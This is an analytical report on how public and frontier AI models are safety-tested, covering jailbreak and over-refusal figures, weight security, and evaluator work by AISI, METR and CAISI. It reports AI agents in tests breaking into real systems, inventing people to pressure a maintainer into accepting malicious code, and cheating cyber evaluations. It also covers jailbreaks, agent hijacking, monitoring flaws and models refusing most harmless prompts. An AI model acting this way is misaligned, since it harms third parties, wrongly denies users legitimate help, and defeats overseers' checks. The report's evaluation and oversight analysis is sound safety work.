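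## Safety testing of publicly built models

Anyone can download the weights of nearly all the public models described so far. Their developers cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, so they have to find the danger before release. The Swiss team that built Apertus 1.5 has published the fullest account of how a public project tried to do this.

### How the Swiss team tested Apertus 1.5

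The team's safety work had three stages: training, benchmarks and a manual review. It designed the training for ordinary use, not determined attackers. Only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million examples in the first round of post-training, less than half a percent, taught the model to refuse. Most of the safety behaviour came from later rounds of alignment, which teach a model to prefer some kinds of answer to others. The team also published a charter of the principles its models should follow and gave the small model an extra round of training on the charter.

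For the second stage, Xu and colleagues ran standard tests of bias, toxic language, hazardous knowledge and willingness to help with harmful requests. They used three of these tests to guide training and held out the rest, so that good scores on the held-out tests would not simply reflect tuning.

In the third stage, the project's head of safety and security wrote a recommendation on each candidate model, and a single danger that was both serious and likely could block its release. Testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian as a language with less training data. Because anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, they also tested versions without refusal training.

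Three outside organisations had early access to the models. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested the models' hacking skills. Spiez Laboratory, part of the Federal Office for Civil Protection, tested the models' knowledge of weapons. The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the federal armaments office, assessed the overall risk. The last two belong to the Swiss defence department, and few universities could match their expertise.

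Xu and colleagues found no reason to block either model. Orange Cyberdefense found them less useful to hackers than other common open-weight models. In the weapons test, neither model gave instructions that were complete enough to follow or that went beyond what is already on the web.

Xu and colleagues left biological and nuclear weapons out of that test because they assumed an attacker working at home, who would lack the equipment for biological weapons and the components for nuclear ones. They accept that a frontier model would need to be tested for both. A separate multiple-choice benchmark includes biology questions, but it measures knowledge rather than how much the model would help someone in a laboratory.

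Other parts of the review were limited. The disinformation test mainly checked whether free online detectors could recognise the models' text, but most readers never use one. In Serbian, the models did not reliably warn users about harmful health advice. The team also tried manual tests on suicide and self-harm, but did not report the results because it was not sure the tests were valid. It keeps its criteria for the most dangerous subjects private, since they could help attackers, and provides the full review only on request.

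About 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tried out the models a month before release. One of the organisations, OnPrem.ai, traced a fault that made the large model invent the results of tools it had called. The team's own tests had missed this.

### Refusing too little and too much

Xu and colleagues measured the models' compliance with harmful requests from part of HarmBench, a standard collection of such requests. The table also shows how often each model correctly answered multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, where guessing would score about 25 percent.

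| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Hazardous questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 35.2% | 51.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 26.5% | 53.5% |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 31.9% | 54.9% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 29.1% | 56.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B (Ai2) | 21.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B (Alibaba) | 1.6% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 39.2% | 57.1% |

The companies' models ranked both first and last on harmful requests, so the table provides no evidence that public developers are generally worse at handling them.

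The 26.5 percent figure for the small Apertus 1.5 model is an average of two very different results. Only 1.3 percent of direct requests succeeded, compared with 31.5 percent of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The average implies about five jailbreaks for every direct request. With equal numbers of each, it would have been about 16 percent.

Alignment also made the models refuse many harmless requests. On a hard set of prompts that sound dangerous but are mostly benign, the small model's refusal rate rose from 3.6 percent after the first round of post-training to 81.5 percent at release. The large model's rose from 2.9 to 67.6 percent. Some of these prompts may deserve a refusal, so the increase is more informative than the final rates. Most of the increase came from a single round of alignment, which raised the small model's rate from 7.6 to 79 percent.

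A second set of tests suggests that this trade-off was avoidable. For *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag translated 200 harmful requests into dozens of languages and wrote harmless requests with similar wording. All three also worked on Apertus 1.5, so the comparison is not independent.

| Model | Harmful, in English | Harmful, translated | Harmful, with jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused |
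|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 31.8% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 16.6% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% | 3.5% |

Qwen3.5 27B blocked almost every harmful request and answered nearly all the harmless ones, but it refused 31 percent of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Native or fluent speakers agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels they checked, so the true rate of mistaken refusals is probably lower than measured for every model.

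Olmo 3.1 refused all the harmful requests when they were in English, but not when they were translated. A project that tested safety only in English could therefore miss most of its model's failures. This matters for public models in Europe, where serving many languages is one of the main reasons for building them.

### Weakness as the main safeguard

Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is "capability limitations, rather than alignment". EPFL had likewise reasoned that the safety of Apertus 1.0 had to depend on what the model could not do, since its weights would be public.

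This is a sensible defence for a model about two years behind the frontier, and it is more honest than relying on refusals that anyone can remove. But a public project that achieved its main goal of reaching the frontier would lose this defence, which is its main safeguard.

In November 2026, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released K2-Horizon, a family of fully open models with up to 375 billion parameters. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the largest model came first or second among five open-weight models on most coding and agent tests, and it beat GPT-5.6 Terra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, on one test of tool use. On tasks like these, the best public models now seem to be much less than two years behind the frontier.

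The university has expanded its safety tests as its models have developed, though gaps remain. *K2-Think* (2025) reports near-perfect scores on four of seven benchmarks of high-risk content and weaker scores on cyber and physical dangers. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the model gave the desired response 86 percent of the time across 72 datasets. For K2-Horizon, the team graded 16,458 answers per model on 88 English tasks, then gave the models 311 further tasks as agents in closed test environments. These tests checked whether the models refused dangerous requests, including some about weapons, but did not measure how much the models' help would advance someone trying to build a weapon. That omission matters more for K2-Horizon than for Apertus, which had outside weapons experts and was much less capable.

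K2-Horizon and K2-V2 both averaged 0.901 out of 1 in the chat tests. K2-V2 resisted jailbreaks better (0.967 against 0.918), while K2-Horizon handled harmless requests better (0.800 against 0.637). The team cautions that both sets of scores are probably optimistic, because it used fixed prompts and a real attacker would adapt to the model's answers. The team also depended on a company's model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to grade the tests.

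Other public developers have tested less. BigScience checked BLOOM for social bias in English and French but not for dangerous capabilities, which hardly anyone tested for in 2022. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) includes standard safety benchmarks. *EuroLLM-22B* lists tests of instruction following, knowledge, science, mathematics, code and translation, but none of safety. Xu and colleagues tried harmful requests that included images on several models. The requests succeeded 52 percent of the time on the EuroLLM project's EuroVLM-9B, 38 and 28.5 percent on the two Apertus 1.5 models, and 18 percent on Google's Gemma 4 12B.

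### What frontier companies do

Frontier companies usually release each major model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Tests of dangerous capabilities go well beyond checking whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main methods: automated tests, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and human uplift trials. In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the difference in their results shows how much the model helped.

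Uplift trials need far more people than the Swiss review had. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 527 participants and 67 experts. The experts judged the participants' plans without knowing which ones a model had helped to write. The developers then added safeguards and repeated the tests.

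Amazon ran automated tests and uplift studies on Nova 2.0 Lite, which is not its most powerful model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) sets the danger threshold at a model that would let a non-expert reliably produce and use such a weapon. Unlike the Swiss review, Amazon's biological evaluation included a test of practical virology.

The biggest difference comes after release. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make such weapons, so it had other AI software monitor conversations as they happened and block dangerous answers. It also tightened security around the weights, for example by requiring two people to approve some kinds of access and limiting how fast data could leave the computers that stored them. The limit on data speed works because weights are large. At 10 megabytes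 a second, copying the 758 gigabytes of the largest K2-Horizon model would take 21 hours, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic did not design these defences to stop the most capable state hackers.

A few months later, Anthropic found that a group it attributed to the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The company spent ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts and warning the targets. A few of the attacks had already succeeded. The developer of an open-weight model would probably never have known about the attacks, and would have had no accounts to close.

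Companies do more safety work than public developers, but they may still not do enough. They write their own system cards and choose what to disclose, although public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute now test some of their models too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* calls the whole field "methodologically immature" and says developers often reveal little about how they test.

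| Task | What public developers have done | What they have not needed to do | What they have not shown they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Trained Apertus, Olmo and K2 models to refuse | Stop expert attackers from getting frontier-level help | Resist jailbreaks without refusing many harmless requests |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Had outside experts test Apertus | Run large uplift trials | Test a model that may really be dangerous |
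| Release decisions | Given a manual review the power to block Apertus | Withhold a finished model | Disappoint sponsors who expect a release |
| Monitoring | Published rules for users | Watch for misuse of a powerful model by millions of users | Detect misuse without reading more than they should |
| Incident response | Fixed faults that outsiders reported | Stop an attack in progress | Act within hours, at any time of day |
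| Weight security | Published the weights on purpose | Keep weights secret | Protect a frontier model from foreign governments |

Most entries in the last column reflect a lack of opportunity, and public developers may be good at some of these tasks. But a public frontier project would have to do all of them with its first dangerous model, without having practised on weaker ones. It could prepare by running an earlier, harmless model on its own servers as if it were dangerous.

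### Open weights and outside research

Published data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) let outsiders do safety research that would be impossible on a closed model. One such study, *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026), found that instructing Apertus 1.5 to keep personal data confidential often failed, and that post-training did not consistently make the model safer.

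Open data can also help explain a fault. Apertus 1.5 sometimes claims that another company made it. The Swiss team searched the model's post-training data and found nothing that would teach it this, so the team suspects a more indirect influence from text that other models wrote. Anyone can check or continue that search. The team has also opened a public website for studies of what happens inside its models, including failed studies. One study used the small model's internal activity to detect when it was about to get stuck repeating itself.

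Open research has produced a safeguard suited to models with openly released weights. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of small models. The models still largely lacked knowledge of the subject after substantial further training on it, and their general abilities did not decline. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Nobody has shown that the method works at frontier scale, where a model might infer much of the missing material.

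However, the developer of an open-weight model has only one chance to judge its safety correctly, before release. Users must accept Apertus 1.5's rules to download it, which gives the team a way to send them updates, but they don't have to install them. Outsiders may also find ways to make a model more capable after its release, much as the reasoning mode improved Apertus 1.5, and the developer will not have tested the result.

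The harm a release can do depends on what people could already download. The Swiss team judged its models partly by comparing them with the web and with other open-weight models. By that standard, Apertus adds little risk, and the benefits for research probably outweigh it. A public frontier model would be ahead of anything people could already download. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so publishing such a model would give everyone its capabilities roughly four months early. The gap would be longer if the Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models. Four months may not matter for most uses, but it would matter for hacking abilities, because software maintainers need time to prepare defenses.

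A project could publish its data and code but withhold the final weights. For a small model, this would offer little protection. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, not counting earlier research, and anyone with that money could follow the published recipe. Repeating a frontier run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which excludes criminals and terrorists but not rival states or companies. A more cautious project would also withhold the recipe and let vetted researchers study the checkpoints on its own computers. That would preserve much of the scientific benefit, but the model would no longer be fully open.

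## Public bodies as operators of hazardous systems and evaluators of AI

A public project that kept its best model on its own servers would have to run a hazardous system for years without a serious accident. No public language model team has had to do this, but governments have long experience with other dangerous technology, and one government programme produced some of the most reliable software ever written.

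### The Space Shuttle's flight software

Computers controlled the Space Shuttle from shortly before launch until it stopped on the runway, so a serious software error could have killed the crew. IBM wrote the main program for NASA. When IBM sold that business in the 1990s, the same group in Houston carried on under new owners.

By 1996 the space shuttle's flight software had about 420,000 lines of code. Its last 11 versions had 17 known errors in total, while a commercial program of that size might have had 5,000. The software never caused the loss of a shuttle in 135 missions.

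Much of the work came before anyone wrote code. When NASA added satellite navigation, the specification for a change of 6,366 lines ran to 2,500 pages. Programmers passed their finished code to a separately managed group of verifiers, who looked for mistakes. The programmers hated having the verifiers find any, so they inspected one another's work first and caught about 85 percent of errors before formal testing began.

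For every error, the group recorded how it arose and how it got past each check, then changed the process that let it through. For example, if a programmer misread a formula because the specification used one symbol for two quantities, the group would correct the line, forbid double use of symbols, and search the rest of the program for the same mistake.

Four computers ran this program in parallel and compared their results. A fifth ran a simpler program from another contractor, in case a fault in the main one stopped all four. In April 1981, the fifth computer could not synchronise with the others, and NASA had to postpone the shuttle's first flight by two days.

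In the mid-1990s the group had about 260 people and cost $35 million a year, or about $83 per line of code, mostly to maintain and modify an existing program. A frontier AI project could easily afford this, but it could not copy the whole method. The method requires a precise specification of correct behaviour, which nobody can write for a language model, and nobody can inspect a model's parameters the way reviewers inspect lines of code. An AI laboratory could more easily copy the group's organisation, by giving its testers their own managers and tracing each safety failure to the step in training or review that allowed it.

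A private contractor wrote this software, although Hart and colleagues' theory predicts that private firms will skimp on quality. The contract probably explains why this case was different. NASA reimbursed the contractor's costs and watched its work closely, so the contractor had little to gain from skimping. NASA was less willing to be overseen itself, and in 1991 GAO had to urge it to set up independent oversight of the software.

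### Challenger and Columbia

NASA paid for such careful software, but it also lost two shuttles and 14 astronauts, both times because of a fault its engineers had already noticed.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 because cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers disputed this advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. The most senior NASA officials involved in the decision did not know about the objection. The temperature at launch was about 36°F (2°C). The presidential commission on the accident attributed part of the pressure on NASA to its plan to reach 24 flights a year, up from nine in 1985.

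Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, praised the software group's checks and warned NASA not to follow some managers' suggestion to cut them. When he asked how likely a flight was to end in disaster, managers said about 1 in 100,000 and working engineers said about 1 in 100. Over the whole shuttle program, 2 of 135 flights ended in disaster.

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, so managers treated it as a repair problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests, and Columbia broke up on its way home. The investigators found that NASA had been hurrying to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and that managers had received a screensaver that counted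 down to the date.

Both accidents fit the prediction that public operators take more risks when their leaders demand speed. NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two years after each one, a pause that many companies would not survive. But the pause after Challenger did not fix the underlying lack of independent safety oversight. The Columbia investigators found that NASA's safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for funding, which made it hard for them to oppose its managers.

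### Stoppages at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which a contractor manages for the Energy Department, designs nuclear weapons and handles plutonium. In July 2004 the laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, halted almost all work after a laser injured a student's eye and two disks of classified data seemed to be missing. Some activities did not resume until early 2005, and estimates of the cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed, although staff had assigned bar codes to them.

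In 2013 a later director, Charles McMillan, stopped most work in the plutonium building after reviewers found weaknesses in how the laboratory prevented criticality accidents, in which too much plutonium in one place starts a chain reaction. In 2011 technicians had lined up eight plutonium rods for a photograph, close enough to risk such an accident. Many of the laboratory's few criticality specialists then left, frustrated with management. The laboratory took more than three years to resume its full range of work.

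During that stoppage, a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository because workers had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the contents. The repository stopped accepting waste for about three years, and the department withheld most of the contractor's fee for the year.

The two directors' decisions are good evidence that a public laboratory can stop dangerous work, even at great expense. But each stoppage followed an accident or a near miss, so the decisions give little reason to think that a laboratory will prevent the danger. The departure of a small group of specialists also helped to close a building that the US weapons programme could not replace. A public AI laboratory might depend as heavily on a few safety engineers, who would have better job offers elsewhere.

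### Protecting the weights

Shutting down work at an AI laboratory does no good once someone has stolen its model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American policy research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the kinds of attackers each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources in RAND's definition |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
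| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The same states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's researchers thought that nobody could yet reach the fifth level, and that getting there would take at least five years and help from national security agencies.

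Academic supercomputing centres were far below that level in May 2020, when intruders broke into machines in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and elsewhere. The intruders used researchers' stolen logins and moved between centres, since many researchers had accounts at several. They mined cryptocurrency on some machines. ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, was offline for about 11 days, and all its users needed new passwords and keys. CSCS, which later provided the computers for Apertus, had to close its systems to outside users.

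People who steal passwords to mine cryptocurrency belong in RAND's second or third group of attackers, so many of these centres were probably at SL1 in practice. Measures such as two-step login have since become more common. An open academic centre could perhaps reach SL2 today, and SL3 if it kept the model on separate machines that only a few employees could use. To reach SL4, it would also have to vet its staff, keep visitors out and control every piece of software it installed, which would make it more like the classified half of a weapons laboratory than a university.

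Secrecy alone is not enough to prevent theft either. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a programmer at the CIA, stole many of the agency's hacking tools. The CIA found out about a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing documents about them. Internal reviewers blamed shared administrator passwords, weak controls on removable drives, and a unit that cared more about building tools than protecting them. They could only estimate that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The larger figure is 45 times the size of the biggest K2-Horizon model. The reviewers also said that if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state instead of publishing them, the CIA might still not have known about the theft.

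AI companies have had security failures too. In 2023 an intruder read discussions on OpenAI's internal message board, and the company did not make this public. A Google engineer, Linwei Ding, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI computers while secretly working with Chinese start-ups. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them online. Neither the OpenAI intruder nor Ding is known to have taken the weights of a leading model, but a theft can go unnoticed for a long time, as one did at the CIA.

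The companies are now tightening their security. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI moved work on its Astra models into isolated test environments, restricted their network connections and improved the protection of their weights. Anthropic did not design its defences for Claude Opus 4 to stop the most capable state hackers, and they probably correspond to about level 3 (SL3) on RAND's five-level security scale. Weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies have much more experience of resisting foreign states than companies or universities do, but the CIA still failed to stop Joshua Schulte, one of its own programmers, from leaking its hacking tools to WikiLeaks.

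### The UK's AI Security Institute

Governments have less experience with frontier AI than with plutonium, but they have built expertise in testing it surprisingly fast. In June 2023 the British technology department had one AI researcher. By May 2024 its new institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), had over 30 technical researchers, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI has since grown to over 100 technical staff. Its annual budget is about £66 million, which is less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure on an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

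AISI has advertised technical jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000. More than half of the top figure is a special allowance added to a civil-service salary. That top figure, about $190,000, is roughly a seventeenth of what Leicht would budget for each of the main technical staff at a frontier laboratory. The institute's growth is therefore good evidence that people will accept less money for work they believe in. But an evaluation institute needs far fewer people than a frontier laboratory, and AISI has not had to recruit a team that can train a frontier model.

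The UK AI Security Institute tests AI companies' models under voluntary agreements, and the companies often let it switch off safeguards that ordinary users cannot. By late 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. As part of a government, it can also draw on national security expertise that private evaluators lack.

AISI's most striking results so far are from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. They did not deliberately leave a way in. The figures in the table are from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

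| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In April, the best model had completed 3 of 10 attempts on an easier network. AISI (2026) cautions that the Zero Energy results do not reflect public use, because the tests ran without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

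A model with a true success rate below 78 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all 12 of 12 attempts. The result is firm for Zero Energy but does not carry over to other networks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a successful test proves a model can do at least that much, while its performance in other settings remains uncertain. In tests by another evaluator, Irregular, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, which used real software and hardware, and none in the top category.

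Even with these caveats, the price matters for security, because RAND's second-level attacker, with a budget of $10,000, could pay for about 60 runs at $168 each. RAND's definitions date from before AI could do this, so a laboratory that meets SL2 or SL3 may now be easier to steal from than its rating implies.

### What evaluators find, and what they may publish

Before it released the first Astra model, OpenAI said that it could not rule out its highest cyber rating, "Critical". AISI's results supported that rating, though AISI was not the first to identify the danger. Outside confirmation is still useful, because a company rating its own models could have reasons to choose a lower rating.

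In other cases, public evaluators have found flaws that companies had missed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and found two security flaws. OpenAI's other protections seemed at first to make the flaws harmless, but CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The same year, government testers found a jailbreak that defeated Anthropic's safeguards on so many kinds of request that the company redesigned part of the system. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, jailbreaks had worked on every model the institute tested.

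CAISI is smaller and more fragile. Congress provided about $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2024. The institute's director left weeks after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed it and put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. Its technical work continued after the change. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which they found to be behind the leading American models in hacking.

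METR, a nonprofit in California, studies the companies as well as their models. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. The Swiss team had also relied on limited capability to defend the safety of Apertus, a much weaker model. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker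 than outsiders could tell.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but judged that the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR based the review only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For METR's next review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared far more of its data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered.

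In a pilot exercise, METR found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

Evaluators such as METR depend on AI companies for access. A company that disliked their findings could give them less access next time, and readers cannot check a conclusion that rests on redacted evidence. Evaluators at a public laboratory could in principle see everything, but a government might classify the results, and then the public would learn less than it now learns from METR.

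### An accident at the evaluator

In July 2026 AISI had a serious accident of its own while testing how well AI agents could hack a simulated network. It had given the agents access to the open internet with the developers' cyber safeguards off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, much as the attackers had done with xz. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

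AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alarm, warned the people affected, published a detailed account and arranged for METR to review the incident. But the behaviour had started three days before the alarm. The test had no monitoring of its own, so the behaviour was caught only by AISI's general security monitoring. AISI admits that it did not reconsider the open internet connection quickly enough as models improved. A week earlier, it had published a finding of cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which gave it some warning.

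Anthropic had similar accidents and was slower to notice them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. Anthropic came across the fourth, from January, only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

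AISI needed three days to notice a problem, and Anthropic needed about seven months. This comparison makes AISI look better than it should, because AISI had 122 runs to examine, while Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Work on that scale also produces other oversights. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content. AISI has never had to keep such a system working every day for millions of users.

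### From testing models to running them

Supporters of public AI can reasonably treat these evaluators as the core of a future safety team. They know how safeguards fail, and they have compared models from several companies, which no company's own staff can do as freely. Some of their work is already close to operations. AISI has stress-tested the monitoring systems that companies use internally, and in October 2026 it published the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. A public laboratory that hired such people would start with its own equivalent of the shuttle's verifiers.

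The sceptical view is that evaluators see a model only briefly. AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November, and OpenAI released it about a week later. OpenAI trained the model beforehand and has had to monitor it ever since. When evaluators report a flaw, the company's engineers fix it.

Short tests also miss rare failures. If an agent does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 runs, the chance of seeing it in a test of 122 runs is

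1 − 0.99999¹²² ≈ 0.0012

or about one in 800. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it even once, an evaluator would need about 300,000 runs. The operator of a popular service would meet the same failure many times a day, and would have to find it among everything else.

Detecting attacks on a running service is a different skill from testing a filter. Suppose a public service handles 100 million conversations a day and its filter wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, producing 100,000 false alarms a day. If one person can check 200 of them, the service needs 500 people on duty every day to review them. It could use AI for most of this work or make the filter less sensitive, but then it would have to decide how many real attacks it was prepared to miss. An evaluator who tests a finished filter doesn't have to deal with the consequences of that decision.

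Methods for testing AI models are immature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and worries that people are talking about auditing and verifying safety before the science can support it. A public laboratory would face the same problem as the evaluators.

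The sceptics seem right about operations. AISI's record shows that a government can recruit a strong testing team within a year or so while paying far less than the companies do, and that the team can respond well to a small emergency. Training a model safely, monitoring its users and protecting its weights would need other specialists and a lot of practice.

Evaluators who moved into a public laboratory would also be judging their own employer's work, as NASA's safety staff were before the Columbia accident. A government that wanted both a public laboratory and independent evaluators would have to keep AISI separate from the laboratory, with its own budget and the right to publish its findings before the laboratory launches a model.
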